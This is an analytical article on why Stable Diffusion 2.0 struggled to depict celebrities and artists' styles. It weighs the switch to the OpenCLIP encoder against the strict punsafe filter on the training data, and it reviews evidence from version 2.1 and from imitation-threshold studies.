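### Rare names and famous ones

The encoder explanation works best for names that worked in version 1 despite being rare in LAION's captions, such as Greg Rutkowski's. The data OpenAI used to train CLIP may have contained much more of his work. CLIP would then have given his name a distinctive embedding, perhaps close to those for other fantasy art, and the U-Net could have learned his style from relatively few examples. In version 2 the encoder and the U-Net both learned from LAION, so both had few examples of any name that was rare there.

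The claim is much less convincing for Robert Downey Jr. He is one of the most photographed actors in the world, and an encoder that can learn an obscure actor's name from a few dozen pictures should learn his easily. Version 2.1 also drew him recognisably with the same encoder, so the encoder cannot have been the only problem in 2.0. The portrait that looked like Steve Carell suggests that the encoder confused the two names, but it was only one picture.

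Between Rutkowski and Downey are thousands of moderately famous people, and for them the explanation is plausible but largely untested.

### Why Stable Diffusion XL used both encoders

In 2023 Stability AI went back to OpenAI's encoder, CLIP ViT-L, but paired it with OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, a larger relative of version 2's encoder. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) runs each prompt through both and joins their outputs token by token, so the U-Net receives 768 values from CLIP and 1,280 from OpenCLIP for each token, or 2,048 in all.

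Podell and colleagues say they used CLIP alongside OpenCLIP because they wanted "a more powerful pre-trained text encoder", and their account of the design doesn't mention celebrities' names. The choice suggests that they thought CLIP added something the much larger OpenCLIP model lacked. That could be knowledge of names, artists' styles or the prompts that people had worked out on version 1. They may also just have found that two encoders worked better than one.

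The return to CLIP is also hard to reconcile with Mostaque's other argument for dropping it, that an encoder with public training data would give the company more control and transparency. If Stability AI had changed encoders to remove celebrities and artists, it probably would not have put the old one back within a year.

SDXL can't show how much the encoder mattered for likenesses in 2.0. Its U-Net has 2.6 billion parameters, three times as many as version 2's, and Stability AI trained it on an internal dataset. If SDXL draws a celebrity whom 2.0 could not, the larger U-Net or the change in training data could be the reason.

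## The claim that the adult-content filter caused the loss

Mostaque blamed the encoder for the loss of artists and celebrities. Two weeks later, his company, Stability AI, released version 2.1 and gave a different reason for 2.0's trouble with people in general. It wrote that it had filtered the training images for adult content and that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". The dataset improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

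Stability AI's admission is fairly good evidence that 2.0 was trained on too few images of people. A company has little reason to invent a mistake of its own, although the post was also advertising the version that fixed it. But the post does not mention celebrities or names, and a model can draw people badly in general while still producing recognizable likenesses of particular people.

### Why Stability AI filtered the images

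Mostaque said the filter was meant to protect children. An image generator can combine things that never appeared together in its training pictures, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model that can draw both children and pornography could therefore produce sexual images of children, even if none were in its training data. Because the model's weights were open, the company could not stop users from requesting such images. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," Mostaque wrote on Discord, as quoted by The Decoder. NSFW, "not safe for work", means sexual or otherwise offensive material.

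Stability AI chose to remove the sexual images. Mostaque told critics that they could restore them by fine-tuning, and that none of them had explained why anyone should publish a model containing both sexual images and images of children. The risk also turned out to be more direct than the one he described. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) reports that LAION-5B has since gone offline because the collection itself contained thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse.

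This reasoning favours a strict filter, because a few missed images could do more harm than many wrongly discarded ones. OpenAI explained a similar choice in a 2022 post about the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. It would rather lose good images than keep bad ones, because teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget something. Its filters for sex and violence removed about 5% of the data, and most of the discarded images did not break its rules.

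### How the classifier scores a picture

LAION left most sexual images in its collection and gave each entry a score called punsafe, so that developers could pick a cutoff and discard every entry that scored above it. To compute the score, the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. A small network then turns the embedding into a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means sexually explicit, according to LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022).

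The classifier never receives the caption, so a famous name cannot affect the score. But when the filter removes a picture captioned with a celebrity's name, the caption is removed too, and the U-Net loses one example linking that name to a face. Stability AI had stopped using OpenAI's CLIP as its text encoder, but it still used CLIP's image encoder to help select 2.0's training images.

LAION's definition of "unsafe" covered more than pornography. Schuhmann and colleagues describe an earlier classifier trained on some 682,000 images in five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" (pornographic anime) and "sexy". They counted the last three as unsafe. The classifier caught 96.45% of the unsafe test images and wrongly rejected 7.96% of the safe ones. They then replaced it with the CLIP-based classifier, which may have learned from similar categories. LAION warns that nobody had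 checked all of the CLIP-based classifier's training labels by hand.

The CLIP-based classifier correctly labelled 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled test images, according to LAION's announcement of the dataset. With a cutoff of 0.5, it marked 2.9% of the English subset as unsafe, or about 67 million images. Beaumont, who wrote the announcement, notes that other cutoffs would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. He doesn't say what share of images would be marked unsafe at the much lower cutoff that Stability AI used.

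The classifier appears to make fewer mistakes on LAION's ordinary pictures, many of which show no people, than on the test images. If it wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless pictures of every kind, these errors alone would exceed the 2.9% of the collection that it marked as unsafe.

### The recipe for version 2.0

Stability AI trained 2.0's U-Net in stages, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-base Model Card* lists:

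| Stage | Steps | Picture size | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550,000 | 256 × 256 | punsafe cutoff 0.1, aesthetic score of at least 4.5 |
| 2 | 850,000 | 512 × 512 | the same set, only images of at least 512 × 512 |
| 3 | 150,000 | not stated | the same set |
| 4 | 140,000 | 768 × 768 | a 768 × 768 subset |

The first two stages produced the 512-pixel model, and the last two turned it into the 768-pixel model. From stage 3 on, the U-Net learned to predict a mixture of the noise and the clean image instead of the noise alone. At the stated batch size of 2,048, stage 2 alone processed about 1.7 billion images, counting repeats. The English subset has only 488 million images larger than 512 pixels in both dimensions, so training must have used many of them several times.

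A photograph of an actor thus had to be large enough, attractive enough and safe enough to be used in stage 2. The size requirement is unlikely to be the relevant change, because version 1 also trained partly on a high-resolution subset. But version 1's U-Net first trained on LAION's English images in general. In 2.0 the punsafe and aesthetic filters applied from the first step, so the U-Net had no earlier stage in which to learn from the pictures they removed.

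Stability AI blamed only the adult-content filter, and the later change to that filter supports this explanation. But the aesthetic filter, which is also a small model that works on CLIP embeddings, may have removed plain snapshots of people that the adult-content filter would have kept. The documents do not say how many images of people each filter removed.

### What a cutoff of 0.1 throws away

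Stable Diffusion 2.0's filter would drop a picture with a punsafe score of 0.15, even though the picture would have an 85% chance of being harmless if the score were an accurate probability. The scores below are invented to illustrate which pictures the filter might drop.

| Picture | Invented punsafe | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain lake | 0.001 | kept | kept |
| Elderly senator at a lectern | 0.01 | kept | kept |
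| Actor in a dinner jacket | 0.03 | kept | kept |
| Actress in a winter coat | 0.12 | kept | dropped |
| Actress in a strapless dress on a red carpet | 0.25 | kept | dropped |
| Swimmer at the end of a race | 0.35 | kept | dropped |
| Lingerie advertisement | 0.80 | dropped | dropped |
| Pornographic photograph | 0.99 | dropped | dropped |

Both cutoffs remove the pornography. The lower one also removes three harmless pictures of people but keeps the picture of the lake, which is the pattern Stability AI described. Such a filter would especially affect celebrities, because so many of their pictures come from premieres, concerts, beaches and magazine shoots.

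Leu and colleagues tested LAION's classifier on real photographs, all of which they treated as harmless. They used a cutoff of 0.7, far more lenient than Stable Diffusion 2.0's. The classifier flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people. It flagged 834 (7.5%) of 11,106 pictures of people from Google's Conceptual Captions, a collection gathered automatically from the web, and 2.1% of those from Microsoft's COCO. Conceptual Captions is probably the better guide to LAION, which also consists of web pictures with their alt-text.

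A cutoff of 0.1 would have dropped all 834 and some others, and the average scores give a rough idea of how many. For pictures without people, the average was 0.001, so no more than about 1.5% of them can have scored above 0.1. For the web pictures of people, it was 0.106, slightly above 2.0's cutoff. The 834 flagged pictures account for between 50% and 70% of that average, so the rest must have averaged between 0.03 and 0.06, and quite a few could have scored above 0.1. The filter therefore probably removed well over 7.5% of harmless pictures like these, but it's impossible to tell from the averages whether it removed 10% or 40%.

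### Which people the filter removes

The error rate varied widely between groups. Among the web pictures, Leu and colleagues found that the classifier flagged 18.5% of those showing women and 0.7% of those showing men. By age, it flagged 12.3% of pictures of people between 15 and 29, 3.5% of those between 30 and 64, and none of the 223 pictures of people over 65. The rate was also higher for people with lighter skin (8.4%) than for those with darker skin (1.9%), though the second group was much smaller.

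The score seems to depend less on clothing than one would expect. Leu and colleagues covered random parts of each picture and recorded how the score changed, to find which parts it depended on. In most of the flagged pictures, these were the faces, especially women's faces. In one picture of a woman beside a man who was showing much more skin, the score depended mainly on her face. That is why the invented table includes an actress in a winter coat. The filter may have dropped many portraits of actresses that showed nothing revealing, and the U-Net needs clear views of a face to learn a likeness.

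OpenAI saw a milder version of the same imbalance with its own filters. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI also trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew mostly men, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

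OpenAI partly corrected this by giving more weight to the kinds of pictures its filters had thinned out. If a picture looked four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data, it counted four times in training. Stability AI's model card mentions no such correction. Reweighting would do little anyway for a person whose pictures had nearly all been removed, because the model would train on the same few photographs more often.

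These results suggest that the filter would have hurt depictions of young actresses and singers most, and those of older male actors least. The best-documented failure does not fit this pattern very well. O'Connor's picture of Robert Downey Jr. looked like Steve Carell, but Downey was in his late fifties, so the filter should have kept most of his photographs.

### Celebrities' names and sexual words

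Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues found a link between celebrities and sexual content inside CLIP itself (*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, 2024). They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until CLIP's embedding of the picture was as close as possible to its embedding of a name. They made 100 pictures per name and ran them through the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a separate filter that blacks out explicit results.

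With one of OpenAI's CLIP models, the checker flagged 94 of the pictures for Dakota Johnson, 88 for Jennifer Lopez, 80 for Demi Lovato, 22 for Leonardo DiCaprio and 7 for George Clooney. Kazemi and colleagues also compared the embedding of Johnson's name with those of 11,913 words, and many of the closest words were sexual.

LAION's classifier receives only the embedding of a picture, not of a name, so a photograph of Johnson gets the same score whether the caption is her name or "woman at a press conference". CLIP's association of her name with sex is therefore not evidence that the filter dropped her photographs.

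There could still be an indirect connection. CLIP's training moves the embedding of a name towards the embeddings of that person's pictures, so if a name is close to sexual words, the pictures may be too. Kazemi and colleagues checked one ordinary photograph of Johnson from the internet and again found several sexual words among the 200 closest. This is more relevant to the filter, because the classifier works on image embeddings from the same family of models. But they checked only one photograph of one actress, and LAION used a larger CLIP model. LAION also trained its classifier on labelled images, so being close to a sexual word may not raise a photograph's punsafe score. Running the classifier on a few hundred photographs of each celebrity would settle whether it does.

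When Kazemi and colleagues repeated the test with an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION's English subset, the count for Johnson fell from 94 to 43 and the count for Lopez from 88 to 19. Version 2's text encoder is a larger model trained on the same data, so it may associate actresses with sex less strongly than version 1's did. This has no obvious bearing on whether it can tell one actress from another.

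### Worse people or lost names

The filter removed pictures of unknown people as well as captioned pictures of celebrities, so the U-Net had fewer faces and bodies to train on. This affects its pictures of everyone, including a celebrity whose photographs all survived. It would produce crooked eyes, bad hands and slightly inaccurate likenesses more easily than a well-drawn picture of the wrong person.

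For very famous people, the loss of their own pictures was probably not decisive. If the filter had removed nine in ten of the pictures captioned with Charlize Theron's name in Willison's small sample, more than 900 would still have remained. An actress with only a few hundred pictures in the whole collection could have lost too many for the model to learn her face, particularly if the new encoder also gave her name a weak signal, since the filter and the encoder would have worsened each other's effects.

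Comparing politicians with actresses is one way to separate the explanations. Politicians are mostly photographed in suits, many of them are men and many are old, and the classifier hardly ever flagged such people in the test by Leu and colleagues. If the filter caused the loss of names, 2.0 should depict a male senator almost as well as 1.5 did, but do much worse on an actress whose name is equally common in LAION's captions. If the encoder caused it, the results should depend on how well the encoder represents the name, whatever the person's sex or clothes. Young female politicians would be a poor choice for this test, because the classifier may reject their faces as readily as those of actresses.

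The loss of painters' styles is harder to attribute to the filter. Greg Rutkowski is known for dragons and battles, and LAION's earlier classifier treated drawings as safe unless they were pornographic. Schuhmann and colleagues also added pictures from WikiArt to the safe examples. One user quoted by Creative Bloq complained that the filter "got triggered by every other classical painting". That may be true of nudes, but the user gave no examples and may have meant the safety checker, which many people knew from version 1 and which works differently. Even if the filter removed old masters' nudes, that would not explain the loss of Rutkowski's style. Something other than the filter must have weakened the effect of his name in prompts, and it could have weakened the effect of actors' names as well.

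Stability AI's admission about the filter and Mostaque's explanation can both be true if the filter made the model worse at depicting people in general and the encoder weakened the effect of particular names. Mostaque's explanation was still incomplete, since a model that is bad at depicting people will also be bad at depicting celebrities.

A more recent experiment suggests that removing the pornography itself did little harm. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on sets of about 8 million pictures with different shares of unsafe ones. Removing all the unsafe pictures, which made up 1.2% of the original set, did not measurably reduce realism, how well pictures matched their captions, or predicted human preference ratings. If that holds for Stable Diffusion, the damage in 2.0 came from the harmless pictures that a cutoff of 0.1 removed.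 The comparison is loose, though, because the experiment's training pictures came largely from other image generators and none of the three measures tests whether a named person is recognisable.

That experiment is useful here more for its design than its result, because it measured the effects of the training data and the text encoder separately. Friedrich and colleagues trained models with and without the unsafe pictures, and repeated this with three text encoders. Filtering lowered the share of unsafe outputs by about 4 percentage points with every encoder. Replacing OpenAI's CLIP with a safer version of it lowered the share by about another 5 points.

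The same approach would work for likenesses. It would involve training four models, one for each combination of old or new encoder and filtered or unfiltered pictures, then using face recognition to score how well each model depicts several hundred celebrities. Training version 2 took about 200,000 hours of processor time, so nobody is likely to do this at full size, but smaller models might be enough. Stability AI unintentionally made part of this comparison when it kept the new encoder but loosened the filter for version 2.1.

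## What version 2.1 restored, and what that shows about the cause

Version 2.1 came out on 7 December 2022, thirteen days after 2.0. Stability AI loosened the adult-content filter and trained the U-Net further, but kept the same text encoder. If 2.1 could draw a face that 2.0 could not, a change of encoder cannot explain the difference. But the company changed the filter and the amount of training together, so it is harder to tell which change helped.

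### The recipe for version 2.1

Stability AI made 2.1 in two sizes, each by fine-tuning the matching 2.0 model. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*, the 768-pixel model had 55,000 more steps at the old punsafe cutoff of 0.1, then 155,000 at a cutoff of 0.98. The 512-pixel model had 220,000 extra steps, all at 0.98, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. Adding the steps from 2.0 gives the share of training that used the looser cutoff:

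| | 768-pixel model | 512-pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps already done for 2.0 | 1,690,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Extra steps at cutoff 0.1 | 55,000 | 0 |
| Extra steps at cutoff 0.98 | 155,000 | 220,000 |
| Total steps | 1,900,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Share at cutoff 0.98 | 8.2% | 13.6% |

These shares are small, but they represent many pictures. At the model card's batch size of 2,048, 155,000 steps process about 317 million pictures, counting repeats. If one caption in 100,000 named a certain actor, the U-Net would train on his pictures about 3,200 times in that stage alone. The last steps could also have changed the U-Net about as much as earlier ones. Developers often reduce the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the network, towards the end of training, but the card lists a constant rate after the first 10,000 steps.

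A cutoff of 0.98 discards only pictures the classifier scores as almost certainly explicit. According to both cards, the extra training used the "same dataset", so the minimum aesthetic score presumably still applied. If so, 2.1's improvement did not come from relaxing the aesthetic filter. Version 2.1 also has the same architecture and number of parameters as 2.0, according to *Stable Diffusion Version 2*, Stability AI's release notes on GitHub.

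### Downey came back, Rutkowski did not

O'Connor had published his comparison of versions 1.5 and 2.0 the day before 2.1 came out, so he added a section on the new model. He made a picture of Robert Downey Jr. with each version, using identical settings. Version 2.1 was able to depict him, unlike 2.0, and O'Connor thought the skin looked better than in 1.5. He then repeated the test with Greg Rutkowski's style, which 2.1 still reproduced less well than 1.5.

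O'Connor attributes the improvement in images of people to the looser filter, as does Stability AI. His test can't confirm this, because 2.1 also had extra training. He found better textures in 2.1 with a more general prompt too, so part of the improvement may not be specific to people.

The test also covers only one actor, apparently with one picture per version. In O'Connor's earlier test, 2.0 drew someone like Steve Carell "at one point", which suggests that some of its other attempts at Downey were better. An unlucky seed could therefore have made the difference between 2.0 and 2.1 look larger than it was.

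Using identical settings did at least rule out a problem with ordinary users' reports. Someone who failed to get a celebrity in November and succeeded in December may have changed the prompt as well as the model. By December, people had had two weeks to learn to write prompts for version 2. Stability AI advertised 2.1 as supporting the new style of prompting while bringing back "many of the old prompts too", and said that negative prompts worked even better than in 2.0.

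Stability AI's examples provide little evidence of how well version 2.1 depicts named people. The company promised "fantastic images of people and pop culture" in its announcement, but the photographic portrait there is of an unnamed blonde woman, made with a negative prompt of 14 terms. The announcement also includes images of superheroes, whom a viewer can recognise by their costumes. Nobody seems to have published a larger test of the same celebrities in 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1.

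### What the unchanged encoder rules out

The encoder gives the same embeddings for the same prompt in 2.0 and 2.1. If 2.1 really is better at depicting Downey, OpenCLIP's embedding of his name must have been distinctive enough for a U-Net to learn his face, so the new encoder had not made his likeness impossible.

The new encoder could still have made an actor's likeness harder to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the U-Net needs 300 pictures of a person with the old encoder and 600 with the new one, and that the strict filter cuts the actor's pictures from 1,000 to 500. The model learns the face with the old encoder and the strict filter, because 500 is more than 300, and with the new encoder and a loose filter, because 1,000 is more than 600. It fails only with the combination in 2.0, because 500 is less than 600. Either loosening the filter or going back to the old encoder would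 restore the likeness, and neither the strict filter nor the new encoder would have caused the loss alone.

Downey's return is also evidence against the claim that Stability AI removed celebrities on purpose, at least in his case. If the company had deleted his name from the captions, a looser filter for sexual content would not have restored it. Stability AI could have quietly added some names back while adjusting the filter, but there is no evidence that it did.

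The filter less clearly explains Downey's return, since even the strict cutoff should have kept most photographs of a man his age. The looser cutoff may have restored pictures of him beside actresses at premieres. Or the U-Net may have become better at drawing his face by learning how faces differ from many more pictures of other people. The extra training alone might also have been enough.

Stability AI could check this with the 768-pixel model as it stood after the first 55,000 extra steps, when it had trained for longer than 2.0 but still only on strictly filtered pictures. If that intermediate model could draw Downey, the extra training would be the reason. If it could not, the looser filter would be the better explanation, though the later steps also added training. The model cards list the finished 2.1 models for download but not this intermediate one.

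Rutkowski's case is better evidence that the encoder was the cause, because loosening the filter did not bring back his style. But Romero's theory that Stability AI deleted artists' names from the captions would also explain this, since the company would have had no reason to restore the names in 2.1.

Brief training on the more loosely filtered pictures may also explain why 2.1 still depicted some celebrities worse than 1.5. The U-Net trained on those pictures for only 8% or 14% of its steps. A model trained on them from the beginning might have learned more faces, even with OpenCLIP.

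### The measured gap between 1.5 and 2.1

The largest measured comparison does not include 2.0. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, an updated version of their Van Gogh paper, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 pictures of each of several hundred people with versions 1.5 and 2.1. They estimated each model's imitation threshold, the number of training images of a person it needs to reproduce that person recognisably. For celebrities, the threshold was 371 images in 1.5 and 617 in 2.1. For politicians, it was 302 and 385.

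So 2.1 was still worse at learning people than 1.5, at least by this measure. In the first version of the paper, Verma and colleagues tried to test their hypothesis that the encoder was responsible. They estimated the thresholds for politicians in versions 1.1 to 1.5 and found them almost the same. That result fits their hypothesis, because all five models use OpenAI's encoder. But they also list the same training data for all five, so the result fits a data-based explanation equally well.

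Version 1.5 had much more training than 1.1, yet the updated paper puts their celebrity thresholds at 371 and 399, and for politicians 1.5's was slightly higher. More steps on similar pictures evidently did little to reduce the number of images a model needed. Extra training alone is therefore somewhat less likely to have restored Downey, though a model can get better at drawing people without its threshold changing.

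The filter may also explain why 2.1's threshold is higher than 1.5's. Verma and colleagues estimated how many pictures of each person LAION-5B contains, and they mention no punsafe cutoff in describing their method. If Stability AI's filters removed two in five of the celebrities' pictures, 2.1's threshold of 617 would correspond to about 370 pictures that the U-Net could use. That is the same as the threshold for 1.5, so the encoder would not be needed to explain the difference. The share they actually removed is unknown, and it would be lower for the last stage of training, when the cutoff was 0.98. The count for 2.1 also covers captions in every language, while Stability AI trained mainly on English ones, according to the model card. This could make 2.1's threshold look higher than it was.

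The difference between celebrities and politicians is too unreliable to support either explanation, because it reversed when the same researchers revised their estimates. The filter should have removed more pictures of actresses than of senators, so the filter explanation predicts that the threshold would rise more for celebrities. In the updated paper it did, rising by 66% for celebrities and 27% for politicians between 1.5 and 2.1. But in the paper's first version, it rose by 45% for celebrities and 58% for politicians.

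Verma and colleagues also tested an older latent diffusion model trained on LAION-400M. Its threshold for celebrities was 626, almost the same as 2.1's. If this is the text-to-image model that Rombach and colleagues trained with its own text encoder, only the two models with low thresholds used OpenAI's CLIP. This fits Mostaque's view that CLIP was unusually good with names. But Verma and colleagues suspect that the older model needed more images because its training set was smaller, and the four models differ in too many ways for the comparison to identify the cause.

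### Four models that would separate the causes

A proper test would require training four models from scratch, one for each combination of encoder and punsafe cutoff. Swapping the encoder in a finished model wouldn't work, because CLIP and OpenCLIP output different numbers of values per token, so the new encoder's output wouldn't fit the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Even if the sizes matched, those layers would have learned to interpret the original encoder's embeddings.

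Everything else would have to stay the same, including the number of steps, the U-Net apart from those layers, the minimum aesthetic score, the picture size and the padding of short prompts, which may have strengthened names in version 1. Researchers would then give all four models the same names, prompts and seeds.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Explanation | CLIP, cutoff 0.98 | CLIP, cutoff 0.1 | OpenCLIP, cutoff 0.98 | OpenCLIP, cutoff 0.1 |
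|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | good | good | poor | poor |
| Filter alone | good | poor | good | poor |
| Encoder and filter together | good | slightly worse | slightly worse | poor |
| Deliberate removal alone | good | good | good | good |

The last row assumes that the researchers use LAION's public captions with all names left in. The model with OpenCLIP and a cutoff of 0.1 would then be a copy of 2.0 without any secret deletions. If it drew celebrities whom the real 2.0 could not, Stability AI must have done something it didn't document, though not necessarily a deletion.

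The results would also show whether the two changes made each other worse. Let R be the share of pictures in which a face-recognition model identifies the right person. The quantity to calculate is

(R for OpenCLIP at 0.98 − R for OpenCLIP at 0.1) − (R for CLIP at 0.98 − R for CLIP at 0.1)

A result near zero means the strict filter does about the same damage with either encoder. A positive result means the filter does more damage with OpenCLIP, as in the invented example of the actor with 1,000 pictures.

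An average over all the names could hide differences between groups, so the researchers should also check whether a model fails mainly on young actresses, which would point to the filter, or on moderately famous people of both sexes, which would point to the encoder. Downey might well be rated "good" in three or even all four of the models.

Existing models roughly match some of the combinations of text encoder and filter. Version 1.5 used CLIP with less strictly filtered pictures, and 2.0 used OpenCLIP with a cutoff of 0.1. Version 2.1 used OpenCLIP with first that cutoff and then a looser one. Stability AI never released a model with CLIP and a cutoff of 0.1. If only one new model could be trained, it should probably be that one, since it would show whether the strict filter could cause the loss without the new encoder.

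Verma and colleagues estimate that finding one person's imitation threshold by training new models would cost about $10 million if the number of pictures could range up to 100,000. Halving the range each time would take about 17 models, at roughly $600,000 each, so four models would cost about $2.4 million. Smaller models would be much cheaper, but they might need more pictures of each person than Stable Diffusion does.

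### How close anyone has come

Nobody appears to have trained the four models and tested them on names. Friedrich and colleagues ran the experiment closest in design, but they measured unsafe pictures instead of likenesses.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper that introduced Google's Imagen, compared generators that differed only in their text encoder. One used CLIP and the other used T5-XXL, a large encoder trained only on text. Their automatic scores were about equal on captions of everyday scenes, but on a harder set of prompts, human raters judged that the T5-XXL pictures matched the text better in all 11 categories. The raters did not judge likenesses, but the result shows that standard scores can miss differences between encoders that people notice, so a test of celebrities would need to measure recognition directly.

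*DiT-Air* (2025) compares generators with two CLIP encoders that differ in whether a word's embedding can also reflect the words after it. Both encoders scored 80.6% on ImageNet, but the generators scored 0.683 and 0.704 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects. An encoder's ImageNet accuracy therefore does not fully predict how well a generator will follow prompts. *TextTIGER* (2025) is more relevant because its prompts name particular people and things. It reports that the encoder affects the results "to some extent", but the generators it compares differ in much more than their encoders.

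Choosing whom to test is easier, because an earlier study offers a good example. *No “Zero-Shot” Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) examines how the number of training examples affects what a model can do. According to the copy on HackerNoon, the researchers took 50,000 people from Wikidata, a public database, and found about 10,000 of them in the captions of one of LAION's collections. They chose 360 of these, taking account of how often each name appeared, and asked version 1.4 for a "headshot" of each for people to judge. They tested no other version of Stable Diffusion, but the same list would work for 2.0 and 2.1.

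That comparison would need no new training. A researcher with a copy of LAION's index could count how many pictures of each person had a punsafe score between 0.1 and 0.98, the range that 2.0 rejected and 2.1 could use. If the looser filter restored the faces, depictions of the people with the largest share of such pictures should have improved most between 2.0 and 2.1. The improvement should have little to do with that share if the extra training was responsible.

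## How many training images a likeness needs

Verma and colleagues estimated imitation thresholds, which give a rough idea of how many photographs of an actor a filter would have to remove before a model could no longer depict him. A developer could also use them to help keep someone's face out of a model. But the estimates are less precise than they look, and part of the rise in the threshold from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1 probably comes from how the researchers counted the images.

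### Estimating a threshold without retraining

Measuring one person's threshold directly would require training new models, which would be expensive, so Verma and colleagues compared different people using finished models. If one actor has 100 training images and another has 1,000, the researchers use the second actor's likeness to estimate what the first actor's would be with 1,000. The result is therefore a threshold for the whole group, and any one member's threshold may be higher or lower.

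The study used four groups of 400 names each: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. In the English part of LAION's data, the number of images per celebrity ranged from zero to an estimated 362,388 for Donald Trump.

To count a person's images, the researchers searched LAION's captions for the name and tried to download up to 100,000 of the matching pictures. About 74% of the links still worked. Captions often name people who are not in the picture, so the researchers used face recognition to compare each picture with up to ten reference photographs of the person. They collected these photographs through Google and had to check them by hand, because all the faces first selected for Miguel Bezos were Jeff Bezos's. A picture counted if its face had a cosine similarity above 0.46 to at least one reference face. Among the reference photographs, pairs showing different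 people never scored above 0.36, and pairs showing the same person never scored below 0.56.

They then generated 1,000 pictures of each person, using 200 random seeds for each of five prompts, such as "Close-up headshot of" followed by the name. The person's score was the average similarity between the generated faces and the ten training images that resembled them most. Using only ten avoids penalising a model for learning one version of a face. For example, Samuel L. Jackson's training images show him at various ages, with and without hair and a beard, but the model always generated him middle-aged and bald.

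The choice of face-recognition model mattered too. FaceNet, the first model tried, mistook two different people for the same person in 14% of comparisons between white men and 36% of those between Black women. For InsightFace, which replaced it, the rates were 3% and 8%.

The last step was to sort the names by number of images and find the point where the scores jump. In its simplest form, this kind of change-point detection tries every possible split k and picks the one that minimises

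Σᵢ≤ₖ (sᵢ − a)² + Σᵢ>ₖ (sᵢ − b)²

Here k is a position in the sorted list, sᵢ is the score of the i-th name, and a and b are the average scores before and after the split. The threshold is the number of images for the name at the best split. The algorithm can find several jumps, in which case the threshold comes from the first.

The 2024 version of the paper gave the result of one run on each full group. The updated version, from December 2025, repeats the calculation on 1,000 random subsets of the names and gives the average:

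| Group | 1.5, updated | 2.1, updated | 1.5, first version | 2.1, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 371 | 617 | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 302 | 385 | 234 | 369 |
| Classical artists | 302 | 330 | 112 | 185 |
| Modern artists | 212 | 292 | 198 | 241 |

The threshold is higher in 2.1 than in 1.5 for every group in both versions of the paper, but the size of the increase is much less stable, as the results for classical artists show. In 1.5, the run on the full group showed jumps at 112 and 360 images. Some random subsets probably showed the first jump and others only the second, so the average of 302 may not correspond to any real change in the model's ability.

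### How far to trust the estimates

Verma and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities from 1 to 5 for their resemblance to real photographs. Half the celebrities were above the threshold and half below. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the automatic scores, so the scores reflect how people judge resemblance.

The threshold itself did somewhat less well. If a rating of 3 or more counts as a likeness, the threshold was right for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%). For artists' styles, the correlation was 0.91 and the threshold was right for 95% of them, but both figures come from one art expert's ratings of 20 styles.

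Researchers tested the threshold, the number of training images a likeness needs, by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten politicians who had become prominent after LAION collected its data, including Javier Milei and Vivek Ramaswamy. They fine-tuned the model separately for each politician, using between 50 and 800 photographs mixed with enough random LAION pictures to make 10,000 images in total. They counted a likeness as successful if it scored at least 0.26, the average for politicians above the threshold in the original model. The ten politicians reached that score on average with 250 photographs, close to the threshold of 234 estimated for version 1.4.

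This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The average score rose fairly steadily, from 0.07 with 50 photographs to 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.36 with 700. There was no marked change at 250, so a slightly different target score would have given a different threshold. The conditions were also much easier than in pretraining, because one picture in 40 in the fine-tuning set showed the politician, while 250 pictures would be about one in nine million in the English part of LAION's data.

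Verma and colleagues also tested the assumption that people with similar numbers of images have similar scores. They compared pairs of names whose counts differed by fewer than ten images, and found an average difference in score of 0.0007 for celebrities. But they appear to have averaged positive and negative differences together, since the figure for classical artists is below zero. Large differences in opposite directions would then cancel out. Thandiwe Newton scored far higher than people with similar counts, so individual differences can be large. Averaging the differences without their signs would have been a better test.

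The margins of error are also easy to misread. The updated paper gives version 1.1's threshold for celebrities as 399 ± 3 in one place and 399 ± 85 in another. The smaller margin is the standard error of the average over 1,000 subsets, and the larger one appears to be the spread between subsets. Converting the standard errors for politicians to spreads gives roughly ±130 in version 1.5 and ±160 in 2.1, so their thresholds of 302 and 385 are not clearly different. The rise for celebrities is larger relative to the spread, which is about ±30 in 1.5 and ±160 in 2.1.

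In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri et al. (2025) studied 372 prolific artists and found that about 20% appeared to have styles at risk of copying. So even with a low threshold for artists, models don't necessarily copy every artist with a large body of work readily.

### Whether the encoder raised the thresholds

Verma and colleagues suspect that the new text encoder raised the threshold, because the first version of their paper put it at 234 or 252 images for politicians in all the version 1 models but 369 in 2.1. The version 1 models share their training data as well as their encoder, so this comparison can't show whether the encoder or the training data made the difference.

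The data could matter because the counts for 2.1 cover LAION-5B before Stability AI filtered it, so they seem to include many pictures that its U-Net was never trained on.

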